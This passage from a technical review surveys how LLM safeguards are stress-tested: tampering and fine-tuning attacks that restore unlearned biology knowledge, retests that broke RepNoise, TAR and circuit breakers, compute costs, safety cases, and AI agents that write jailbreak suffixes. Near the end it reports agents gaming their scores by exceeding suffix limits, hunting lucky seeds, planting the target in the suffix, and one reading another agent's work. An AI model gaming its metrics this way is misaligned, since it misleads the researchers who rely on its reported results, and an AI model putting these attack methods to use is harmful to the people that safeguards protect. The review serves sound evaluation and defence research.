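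They made 64 models by training Llama 3 8B to forget hazardous biology, using eight unlearning methods and saving eight checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages of training) for each. A public model trained with one of the same methods brought the total to 65. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. To check that a method hadn't simply ruined the model, they computed an unlearning score:

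score = (fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − 25%)

The best method lowered accuracy from 70% to 26% and the measure of general ability by 1 point, so its score is (44 − 1) / (70 − 25) = 0.96.

They then ran 11 attacks on every model. Five changed only the text: GCG, AutoPrompt, PAIR, a handwritten prompt, and BEAST, a search that uses token probabilities instead of gradients. The other six were tampering attacks: embedding perturbation, latent perturbation, pruning (deleting the least important weights), fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text, and two forms of fine-tuning on biology papers. One form adjusts all the weights, and the other, LoRA, trains a small add-on. Each attack had to work on any question, to reduce the chance that the attack itself supplied the answers.

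The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy for the original model and the best checkpoint from four of the eight methods.

| Method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0 |
| RMU, which disrupts activations on hazardous text | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| ELM, which trains the model to imitate ignorance | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
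| Representation rerouting, the circuit-breaker method | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

Tampering recovered 40 points on the rerouted model, while the text attacks produced a rise of 2. A developer who had run only the text attacks might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. TAR resisted tampering, but it had badly damaged the model's fluency.

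A single step of fine-tuning on non-hazardous biology text raised accuracy by more than 25 points on six of the eight methods. One step on such text is very unlikely to teach a model that much hazardous biology, which is evidence against the objection that fine-tuning on biology papers teaches the model the answers. Che and colleagues state that all their fine-tuning took at most 16 steps, although their list of settings includes runs of up to 50.

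To see whether the attacks exploit similar weaknesses, researchers built a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 11 attacks, and gave more weight to models with better unlearning scores. Principal component analysis, which looks for a few combined scores that reproduce most of a table, found that three such scores per model explained 89% of the variation. If unseen attacks follow the same pattern, results from known attacks should help to predict how models will fare against them.

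The correlations partly support this. Success with embedding attacks, latent attacks, pruning and harmless fine-tuning tended to rise and fall with the success of text attacks. The two stronger kinds of fine-tuning were useful in another way, because the better of the two matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models.

Che and colleagues also used a private text attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Only the team members at the institute knew how it worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations with the attack's success were weaker than before, and only those for pruning and harmless fine-tuning were still clear. When the institute's own biology test replaced WMDP-Bio, tampering results from WMDP-Bio predicted little. The method may therefore work for new attacks but not for new subjects.

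Finally, Che and colleagues fitted linear formulas to predict the worst result among the text attacks from the results of a few other attacks, and tested each formula on an unlearning method not used to fit it. With four predictors, allowing tampering attacks as predictors raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. (The matching chart plots R², the share of variation explained, so these figures may be R² instead.) The gain is modest, partly because the two strongest text attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, perform so similarly that the results of one nearly predict those of the other. They expect tampering attacks to help more when the unseen attack is truly different. Tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of the average text attack.

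### How far these results reach

All 65 models descend from Llama 3 8B, and the eight checkpoints from each training run resemble one another. If the checkpoints within each run behaved almost identically, the 65 points would carry about as much information as nine. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the points are not independent and report no formal significance test for the correlations.

The claim that fine-tuning gives a conservative estimate has a more basic problem. The 64-of-65 result compares fine-tuning with the best text attack the team tried, which is only a lower bound on what text attacks can achieve. Those attacks were often weak, as the 2-point rise on the rerouted model shows, so they were not hard to beat. A stronger text attack could outperform fine-tuning on some models.

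A second set of experiments, on jailbreaking, gave somewhat similar results. Che and colleagues ran the same kinds of attack on nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply. Fine-tuning again beat the text attacks on eight of the nine. There was no clear correlation between the success of tampering and ordinary text attacks, though nine models are too few to settle the question. The success of the tampering attacks did correlate with that of a private attack from the company Haize Labs that works over several messages, but generally did not exceed it. Testing a fine-tuned model with single requests may therefore underestimate what a skilled person can get in a conversation. Three components explained 96% of the variation in this experiment, which is less impressive than it sounds because a table with nine rows needs at most eight components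 to explain all of it.

*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) measured how well three faster tests predicted the results of six text attacks on 33 fairly small open models from six families. The text attacks covered 300 harmful requests, with 727 different inputs per request, and a request counted as broken if any input succeeded. Embedding attacks ranked models from different families in much the same order as the text attacks did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. Sending the harmful request unchanged predicted the order even better, at 0.94.

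This supports the idea that a model weak against one kind of attack tends to be weak against others, and it extends the finding to several model families. It also weakens the case for needing the weights, since plain requests ranked models best when there were at least 50 requests. Embedding attacks ranked models better with fewer requests, and their success rates had a more linear relationship with those of the text attacks. A plain request usually succeeded less than 5% of the time except on very weak models, so it can rank models without showing how badly each one fails. Even a test that ranks 33 models correctly may underestimate the worst case of every one.

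In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights, trying 40 configurations of each attack on each model. On the StrongREJECT scale from 0 to 1, every model reached at least 0.74 under some attack while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a general-knowledge test. Limited trials on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and a 70-billion-weight Llama model gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93. The finding that tampering defeats current safeguards therefore holds well beyond Che and colleagues' one base model. But Hossain, Kowal and colleagues did not repeat that study's central test, which was whether fine-tuning outdoes text attacks that the testers had not seen.

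### False alarms

A tampering attack gives a false alarm if it reveals a failure that no text could cause. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that activation steering almost surely produces internal states that no prompt can reproduce exactly.

Their proof relies on prompts being countable, while activations can vary continuously. Suppose that activations are single numbers and that the only three possible prompts produce 0, 1 and 3. If a tester adds a randomly chosen real number to 0, the chance of landing exactly on 1 or 3 is zero. Real activations have thousands of numbers and depend on the weights in complicated ways, but the distance between a steered activation and another prompt's activation is a smooth function of the weights. Unless a function of this kind is zero everywhere, the chance that randomly initialised weights make it zero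 is itself zero. Earlier work showed that training preserves a closely related property. Mishra and colleagues extend the result to vectors computed by subtracting averages, as in refusal steering. They also show that a vector chosen to force a match at one token will almost surely fail to match at the next.

In three small open models, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token every time on steered ones. The closest tokens it could find usually spelled out the original prompt, which the model still refused. The steered activations were therefore not ones that a cleverer prompt would have produced.

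The theorem rules out only exact matches. In the example with three prompts, adding 0.97 to 0 gives a value that matches no prompt but is very close to 1, and a model might behave almost the same at both values. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Their theory also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. A test on one heavily rounded model still gave the same result. A prompt can also cause the same behaviour through quite different activations. When the researchers filled the prompt with examples of compliance, the model began to answer harmful requests while its activations moved further from the steered ones.

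They also compared steering with a simple text attack on seven models, counting stock refusal phrases. On six models, the text attack succeeded on at least 77% of requests and steering on at least 98%. On the seventh, Llama 3 8B after latent adversarial training, the text attack succeeded on 0% and steering on 91%. Steering therefore seems to overstate the risk to this model from attackers who can only send text, although the 0% may reflect the weakness of the text attack more than the robustness of the model, since Sheshadri and colleagues jailbroke their own Llama 3 model by hand after this kind of training.

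Embedding attacks raise the same difficulty. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that replacing an optimised embedding with the nearest real tokens consistently destroyed its effect, because those tokens were too far from the embedding for the attack to work. This shows that one way of converting the embedding into text fails, but not whether some other text would work.

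Tampering can also damage a model so badly that its harm scores overstate the danger. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much ability the model could lose, fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the general-knowledge test from 59% to 18%. The model no longer refused and got high harm scores, but it would have been of little practical help.

### False comfort

A failed attack does not show that a safeguard is strong, because the attack may have been weak or the defence may have masked the gradients. Nasr and colleagues note that gradient attacks on text are especially prone to this problem, but tampering attacks can also be weak.

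In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested RepNoise and TAR, two defences meant to survive fine-tuning. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful material towards random noise. Its developers reported that a defended Llama 2 model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR is the method that resisted tampering in Che and colleagues' experiments. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced it as the first method to hold up under the red-teaming its developers considered, and they reported that it resisted up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

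The original RepNoise test always fed the training examples to the model in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran the attack five times. At two of the attack strengths, the most successful run made the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one. The original TAR paper reported that two of three attacks failed and that the third raised accuracy on hazardous biology to about 45%. Over five runs, each attack's most successful run exceeded 60%, close to the level before unlearning. An attacker can also repeat the fine-tuning and keep the best copy, so the most successful run is the one that matters for the worst case.

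The attacks also became more reliable with a widely used training program in place of the developers' own code, and with a minor adjustment to the training schedule. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on the biology test, the same as guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45%, before any fine-tuning. TAR's developers later released a version that fixed this, but it gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original model.

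Qi and colleagues also found that some attacks on TAR had failed because gradients became extremely large in the first few steps and destabilised the training. Once they stabilised those steps, the attack succeeded consistently. The defence had disrupted the optimiser without removing the knowledge, much as gradient masking disrupts attacks on inputs without removing the vulnerability. Che and colleagues' figure of 36% for TAR, which came from much shorter fine-tuning, is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was gone.

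A defence can also look strong because testers tried only the kind of attack it was built to stop. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked defended models with well-known methods that don't involve harmful fine-tuning. On three sets of harmful requests, these methods raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

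Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weakened fine-tuning attack on Qwen3-8B, and it cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every defence they tuned this way left a score of at least 0.82. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which they cite, developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

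### Public weights and models behind an interface

When anyone can download a model, the worst case is a maximum over changes to the weights as well as over inputs:

W_open = max over weights θ′ and inputs x of H(θ′, x)

An attacker who can change the weights can also leave them unchanged, so W_open is at least as high as the worst case for text attacks. A successful fine-tuning attack counts toward W_open even if no text has the same effect, and a low success rate for text attacks is almost irrelevant to it.

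OpenAI estimated the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts until it refused almost none, while its general abilities stayed intact. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. Testing only the released model would have missed the resulting capability in biology. On one set of biology questions, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, but after the training it scored above the human expert baseline.

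The fine-tuned model still did worse overall than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, it was about as capable as the best open models of the time, or marginally better. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release the original model. Their comparison is cautious in that they did not fine-tune the other open models in the same way, and so understated what those models could do. The fine-tuned model's results could still understate the worst case, since they are only the best that one team achieved, but a large underestimate is less likely because the team had OpenAI's own training methods.

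*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that the public cannot change the weights of a model behind an interface. A successful tampering attack on such a model is therefore only a warning, which a tester can follow up by looking for a text input that has the same effect. If a serious search finds none, the developer has some evidence, though not proof, that ordinary users cannot cause the failure. Mishra and colleagues recommend reporting text attacks and internal attacks separately, because a single figure for "jailbreakability" does not show who could carry out the attack.

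Tampering tests can still help estimate how much harm a jailbreak could do. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 trained not to refuse as an "upper-bound proxy" for what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the model or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. The proxy is plausible because jailbreaks tend to make answers worse, so a model that never refuses should usually do at least as well as a jailbroken one. It is not a strict upper bound, since an attacker might give the model better tools than the testers did.

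### Why nobody can offer a proof

A formal guarantee would have to cover every allowed input. There are far too many to check one by one, and *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* calls full certification over tokens intractable.

Another approach would be to calculate an upper bound on the latent worst case instead of searching for its maximum. This involves working out, layer by layer, a range that each number in the activations must stay within. The ranges can be too wide because the calculation ignores how the numbers depend on one another. For example, x − x is always 0, but if x lies between −1 and 1, treating the two terms separately gives a range from −2 to 2. This excess width can build up over dozens of layers until the final range permits any reply. A proof would also need a mathematical definition of a harmful reply, and existing judges don't provide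 a reliable one.

Guarantees do exist for narrower claims. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an upper limit on how often attacks can succeed, assuming that they change the input only slightly and do harm only if they change the output. Such attacks can work only on inputs where some slight change alters the output. If those make up 3% of inputs, the limit is 3%. If the model also gives bad outputs to 1% of unaltered inputs, the limit becomes 4%. Jailbreaks can violate the first assumption by adding whole paragraphs, and the paper states that its limit doesn't apply to them.

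A certificate of tamper resistance would guarantee that an attacker needs a minimum number of training updates to restore a forbidden ability. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) distinguishes a certificate against a single attack from one that covers a whole family of attacks. If a certificate covers only one fine-tuning algorithm, an attacker can switch to one that adjusts its step sizes as it goes. TAR's early resistance to some training schedules but not others shows why this distinction matters in practice.

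### What a safety case may claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Attacks provide only lower bounds on worst-case behaviour, so a safety case can't use attack results to claim that no prompt will ever obtain a dangerous answer. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers restrict their claims to the threat model they tested, meaning the abilities, tools and resources they assume an attacker has. They compare this to the ratings for household safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts.

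A comparable claim about a model might be that testers with the weights, a written description of the defence and a stated budget ran text, embedding and fine-tuning attacks several times each and did not obtain a specified kind of help. The claim is stronger if the same attacks had already broken an undefended copy, which shows that they can work. It is stronger still if some of the testers used methods the developer had not seen, as the UK AI Security Institute did for Che and colleagues.

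If a copy of the model that has been fine-tuned to stop refusing and given expert training still falls short of a dangerous level of ability, the developer doesn't need to show that the safeguards are strong. This is essentially the argument for releasing gpt-oss. Its weak point is that the training may not have drawn out everything the model could do, and the argument fails once the fine-tuned copy reaches the dangerous level.

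The developer then has to argue that the safeguards will hold, and the evidence for that is weaker. A developer of a closed model could use fine-tuning as a stress test, as an engineer overloads a bridge, and report that even this attack recovered little. But the engineer can say that the bridge carried three times its expected weight, while fine-tuning and prompting have no common unit, so the size of the developer's margin is unknown. Che and colleagues' results of 64 of 65 and 60 of 65 are the best available evidence that a margin usually exists, but the private attack over several messages suggests that it can disappear. Even a careful safety case of this kind therefore needs an expiry condition, such as a fresh review whenever somebody publishes a new type of attack or the developer changes the model.

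## The skill and computing power these tests require

When an attack fails, either the safeguard held or the attack was badly made. A careless test can produce a success rate far below the worst case. Some errors that later researchers corrected were in ordinary steps, such as formatting a prompt or choosing a step size.

### The steps of a competent test

Suppose a developer claims that a new training method makes an open model refuse harmful requests even under attack, and a tester who has the model's weights wants to check the claim.

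The tester first has to run the model as its developer intended. This means reproducing the chat format (the markers that separate a user's message from the reply), the way text splits into tokens, the system prompt and the numerical precision, which takes engineering skill and patience. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 papers with public code on defences for image classifiers. After a few hours' work on each, they could get the code from only 46 to run.

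A mistake at this stage, such as the overlooked space in Beyer and colleagues' tests of Llama 2 7B, can make a model look safer than it is. It can also make an attack look more effective than it is, for instance when a suffix works as a list of tokens but turns into different tokens when someone types it. An easy check is to send plain requests first and compare the refusal rate with the one the developer published.

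The tester then chooses an objective, which requires some idea of what the training changed inside the model. For example, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* compared the activations of Llama 3 8B with and without circuit breakers while the model processed the opening of a harmful reply. The two sets began to diverge sharply during that opening, from about layer 10 onwards. A search that only forces the opening words can therefore produce them and still get nothing useful afterwards. This is why the model looked nearly immune to GCG until Geisler and colleagues scored the whole reply.

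Testers have to decide how many steps, candidates, attempts and requests a test will use. Suppose a search needs about 100 steps to break the original model and 600 to break the defended one. A tester who allows 500 steps for both will record attack success rates of 100% and 0%, and will conclude that the defence works when it has only made the attack take six times as many steps. Plotting the loss helps catch this mistake, because a loss that is still falling at the last step shows that the search ended too early.

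Tuning means trying different settings for the attack, such as its step size or the number of candidates. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, gave 25 published suffix methods 100 tuning trials each on one model, then measured how well the best of them forced five open models to write random tokens. Tuning lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26. TAO-Attack, published three years after GCG, also scored 3.26 with its default settings. Someone who compared the newer method with untuned GCG would credit a better algorithm for a gain that tuning alone can provide. (The comparison covers only the search, because Panfilov and colleagues removed the parts of TAO-Attack that target refusals.)

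Tuning can also overfit. One tuned method reached a loss of 1.70 on the targets used for tuning but 2.45 on new ones, so testers should tune on one set of requests and report results on another.

The tester also has to check that a low loss reflects a change in the model's behaviour. In another *Claudini* experiment, the strongest existing method reached a loss of 0.02 on the request used for development, and the best new method reached 0.13. On 40 new requests, the existing method had a loss of 0.91 and succeeded 47.5% of the time, while the new method had a loss of 0.23 and succeeded 80% of the time. A tester who looked only at the development loss would have chosen the weaker attack. The tester also has to read a sample of the replies, because judges make mistakes.

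If the attack does worse on the defended model than on the original, the tester has to adapt it. This takes someone who can read the defence's code and think of a way around it, or at least retrain an automated attacker against it. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports what happens without this step. It proposes HoS, a defence against prompt injection that learns how strongly each of the model's attention heads should ignore untrusted text. The developers compared it with SecAlign, which trains a model to disregard injected instructions. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models to write injections, with separate attackers for each version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. The table gives success rates on 100 cases held out from the attackers' training.

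| Attacker | No defence | SecAlign | HoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed injections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained against the undefended model | 95.0% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| Trained against SecAlign | 97.2% | 85.2% | 10.0% |
| Trained against HoS | 89.0% | 45.6% | 2.6% |

The fixed injections would have given SecAlign a perfect score, but they would also have found no weakness in the undefended model. The tester should have taken this as a sign that the attack was too weak for any comparison. An attacker trained on the undefended model would have made SecAlign look fairly strong.

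When an adapted attack also fails, testers have to find out why. The attacker trained against HoS succeeded on HoS only 2.6% of the time, less often than the attacker trained against SecAlign did on HoS. Training on the actual target should help, so the low rate probably reflects poor training of the attacker. Reinforcement learning works by repeating what succeeded, and an attacker that almost never succeeds has little to repeat. HoS's developers had tried to prevent this by also training each attacker on an easier target. They rightly report the highest rate, 10.0%, as their result for HoS, though they were still testing their own defence.

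Researchers who attack image classifiers have developed more systematic ways to diagnose failed attacks. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) proposes automatic checks for such failures and applies them to seven published defences. One defended classifier labelled 48% of pictures correctly in its original test, but none after the researchers repaired the attack. Developers can run such checks before they publish. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) checks its own defence for the known signs of gradient masking, and reports that attacks grew stronger with more steps and reached 100% success when the allowed change was large enough. Such checks rule out some of the ways a test can mislead, but they don't prove that a defence works.

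The last step is to report the test's limits. In *Heads of Security*, fixed injections fooled the undefended GPT-OSS-20B in 7% to 8% of cases at low reasoning effort and in none at medium effort. Reporting the 0% without the effort setting would mislead a company that runs the model at low effort to save money. *Claudini* states that its searches worked on tokens and that some of the resulting suffixes may not survive conversion to text. Without that statement, readers would assume that anyone could type the suffixes.

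### The same defence, tested twice

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler repeated several of these steps on the defence. An embedding attack without a size limit should break any model, so its low success rates on the defended models made them suspicious. They then made three changes.

Schwinn and Geisler first changed the rule for updating the embeddings, keeping the original step size. Ordinary gradient descent moves each number in proportion to its gradient, so a step size that suits large gradients does almost nothing when gradients are small. They instead used only the sign of each gradient, which moves every number by the same amount. For example, with a step size of 0.1 and a gradient of (0.002, −0.5), the ordinary rule changes the embedding by (−0.0002, 0.05) and the signed rule by (−0.1, 0.1).

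Schwinn and Geisler also changed the attack's starting point. The original attack began from a row of identical letters. When they read the replies, they saw that the models produced the target opening and then kept repeating the letter, so they started instead from an ordinary sentence that asked the model to comply.

Finally, they had the model reply after every five steps of the attack, for a total of 20 replies per request, and counted the attack on a request as successful if any reply was harmful.

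| Attack | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding attack | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New update rule and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

The middle row is the fairest comparison with the original test because those two changes took no extra computation. The last change gives the attacker 20 chances, which alters the scoring as well as the attack. Comparing 9.6% with 100% would therefore overstate how much of the gap came from better optimisation.

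The attack had 20 chances per request, so the judge's errors alone could have produced the 100% success rate. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 random replies and found one that the judge had wrongly counted as a success, though other replies to the same request did succeed. Among 20 replies that the judge had counted as failures, they found three successes. The samples are small, but the judge does not seem to have inflated the result.

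The re-examination reportedly involved no tuning and used the first starting sentence tried. It needed little computing power, but it depended on knowing what an unlimited attack should achieve and on reading the failed replies.

### What the computation costs

*Claudini* uses a formula to give every method the same computing budget. Running a model with N weights on one token takes about 2N arithmetic operations, and computing the gradient takes about 4N more. For a model with 7 billion weights and a text of 100 tokens, a run takes 1.4 × 10¹² operations, and a run plus its gradient takes 4.2 × 10¹².

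The table uses this formula to give rough estimates for the main kinds of attack, assuming a data-centre GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. The estimates leave out the time for writing and judging replies. The settings for refusal-direction ablation and fine-tuning are only plausible examples.

| Attack on a 7-billion-weight model | What the tester computes | Operations | Time on one GPU |
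|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, with a separate suffix for each of 100 requests | 500 gradients and 256,000 runs per request | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 100 hours |
| Embedding attack or latent perturbation, separate for each of 100 requests | 100 gradients per request | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ | 7 minutes |
| Universal embedding attack | 90 steps on 130 requests | 4.9 × 10¹⁶ | 8 minutes |
| Refusal-direction ablation | 256 runs to compute the candidates, then 9,600 runs to choose among 150 of them | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 2 minutes |
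| Short fine-tuning | gradients for 128,000 tokens of training text | 5.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1 minute |

The estimates are consistent with the speed advantage Schwinn and colleagues measured for embedding attacks. Their attack needed nine gradients on average, which take 3.8 × 10¹³ operations, about a ten-thousandth of the 3.6 × 10¹⁷ needed for one GCG suffix.

All the methods except GCG take minutes, and the tester may spend longer generating replies than attacking. In ablation, computing the directions takes seconds, and most of the time goes into comparing them. These methods are fast enough to repeat with different settings, and a tester could run 40 configurations of the short fine-tuning attack in under an hour.

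Memory limits which models a tester can attack. Each weight usually takes 16 bits, so a 7-billion-weight model takes about 14 GB, which fits on one good GPU, and a 70-billion-weight model takes 140 GB. Panfilov and colleagues rounded their 70-billion-weight model's weights to 4 bits, which cuts the memory needed to about 35 GB, and ran each attack on one GPU with 192 GB of memory. Computing time also grows with the number of weights. At the same assumed speed, 100 GCG suffixes for a 70-billion-weight model would take 1,000 GPU-hours.

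Reinforcement learning against a model requires a different resource, a large number of replies. Each attacker in *Heads of Security* trained for 1,240 steps with 80 attempts per step, so it needed about 99,000 replies from its main and easier targets. That is feasible for anyone who runs the model, but a company that serves a model through an interface can notice and block such traffic.

Tuning can take more computation than the attack itself. *Claudini* used 2,500 tuning trials. If each trial used only one search at the experiment's budget of 10¹⁷ operations, the total would be about 700 GPU-hours at the assumed speed. Few test reports mention a comparable effort. Much of the remaining work is done by people who know which settings are worth trying, though AI agents might reduce the time this takes.

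### Agents that write attacks

*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether an AI agent can carry out an adaptive attack on its own. The agent receives the code of a defence for image classifiers and has to alter 1,000 images slightly, so that the classifier's accuracy falls below half of its normal level. The benchmark has 51 defences from real research code and 24 that a teaching course had rewritten as clean exercises. In the March 2025 version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 21% of the real defences and 54% of the exercises, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% and 75%. Skill on the exercises did not carry over to the research code, where both models did worse and their ranking reversed.

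Carlini and colleagues split the agent's work into four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, obtained a gradient for 22, produced a working one-step attack for 13, and broke 11 with a full attack. Some failures were engineering problems, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of one software library. Others were failures of judgement. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented one that just added up the pixels, so the code ran but produced a useless gradient. The agent never found the fix when a defence masked its gradients.

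The cost was only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, and one GPU with 16 GB of memory could process all 75 defences in 24 to 56 hours. The agents soon improved. In the version published in July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises, while their best combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so these results are better evidence of where agents fail than of how often they would fail today.

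In *Claudini*, the agent writes a better search algorithm for suffixes rather than attacking a particular defence. People can then run the algorithm on any model. The agent starts with a library of 33 published methods. In each round it reads earlier methods and their scores, writes a new method as a program, runs it on a fixed computing budget and uses the result to plan the next one.

Panfilov and colleagues first used this loop to attack GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if the model classified a dangerous request as safe. In two independent runs, agents running Claude Opus 4.6 developed attack methods on a single request with a small budget. The researchers then tested the methods on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best methods from the two runs succeeded on 75% and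 80% of these requests, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method.

The size of that gain is uncertain. Panfilov and colleagues chose which method to report from each run by its success rate on the same 40 requests, which favours methods that did well by luck. They describe tuning the existing methods only for their other experiment, so part of the gap may come from comparing a tuned attack with untuned ones. An appendix also lists a 40% success rate for the method that scores 75% in the main results, apparently a leftover from an earlier version. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 13 requests out of 40. To get a harmful answer, an attacker would also need the same text that fooled the filter to get past the refusal training of the model behind it.

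The other experiment gives stronger evidence that the new methods are good in general. The agents developed them by forcing three small open models to output random tokens, so the methods could not exploit anything about harmful requests. Panfilov and colleagues then used them for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it, on 50 tasks that the agents had not seen. The goal was to make the model print one chosen harmless word. The best agent-written methods succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best existing method after tuning. These rates are for suffixes fed in as tokens and could be lower for typed text.

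The best of the new methods had an average loss of 1.85 on random tokens across five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method written by people. But the new methods were not better on every model. On Llama 2 7B, the agents' two best methods had losses of 4.17 and 4.49, while ordinary GCG had a loss of 4.15 untuned and 3.05 after tuning. A tester who ran only an agent-written attack would have overestimated that model's resistance.

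### What the agents took from earlier research

Most of the progress came from combining and tuning published ideas. One successful method combined MAC's momentum with TAO-Attack's way of ranking tokens. Another merged a continuous relaxation with a method of rescaling gradients inside the model, and two agents built on different language models found it independently. Most versions changed only settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to escape a suffix that no small change improves, for instance by replacing some tokens at random and searching again.

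To measure how much the library mattered, Panfilov and colleagues also ran the loop with only GCG to start from. The agents could still use the internet, but they did much worse. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had all 33 existing methods, and GPT-5.5 reached 6.03, compared with 1.06. Claude found one published method online and downloaded a small model to use with it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that their set-up is partly responsible, because the agents could only test complete methods, whereas a researcher would also try out half-finished ideas. They regard the results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

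The agents also raised their scores without improving their attack methods. In one run on the filter, after about 95 versions, the agent started to lengthen the suffix beyond the permitted size. It then searched for lucky random seeds and started each search from the best suffix of the previous one, which got around the limit on computation. The best legitimate method in that run had a loss of about 1.2 on the development request. The tricks lowered the loss to 0.03 but did not help on the held-out requests.

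GPT-5.5 found a subtler flaw within eight attempts. In the random-token task the suffix was longer than the target, so the agent could write the target into the starting suffix and let the model repeat it. This method follows the rules but is useless as an attack algorithm. It scored a loss of 0.04 on held-out targets, lower than any other agent's best method, because the trick works for any target. Its weakness appeared only in the prompt-injection test, where it did worse than the best tuned method written by people. Panfilov and colleagues told the agent to drop the idea and left the result out of the main comparison. In the run without the library, GPT-5.5 also noticed that a Claude run was using the same computers, read its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the GPT-5.5 run and restarted it from an earlier point.

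### Cheap attacks and scarce judgement

Strong evidence suggests that attacks are getting cheap. The agents in *Claudini* ran on ordinary subscriptions costing $20 to $200 and used five GPUs at a time. The GPT-5.5 run took about 19 minutes per experiment, or roughly 32 hours for 100 experiments. The cheapest subscription was enough for Kimi K2.6, whose best method matched Claude's on random tokens and succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign-70B. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a benchmark of 70 challenges in which agents attack AI systems without seeing the weights. The best models solved up to 61% of them and were over 5,000 times more efficient than people on the difficult challenges.

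Panfilov and colleagues conclude that a defence should at least survive an agent-driven search before anyone claims it is robust. Some developers have begun to test their own defences this way. *Heads of Security*, for example, includes a Claudini search among the attacks on its own defence. The proposal is sensible because an agent can do much of the tuning that human testers often skip. It would also make it harder for a developer to present an untuned attack as a serious test.

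But this kind of search only improves a number, and people still have to check that it measures the right thing. Held-out requests exposed the longer suffixes and lucky seeds automatically, so good test design can replace some expert reading. They did not expose GPT-5.5's shortcut. Catching that took a person who understood the task's purpose, or a second task that someone had thought to include. People also chose the target models, set the computing budget and decided what counted as a success. If a chat format is wrong or a judge flags harmless replies as harmful, an agent will optimise against the error as quickly as against the safeguard.

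An agent could in principle take over these checks. A 2025 model produced the pixel-summing gradient in *AutoAdvExBench*, and newer models may notice such mistakes. But none of these studies measured that ability. They scored agents on whether attacks worked, and people judged whether the scores were valid.

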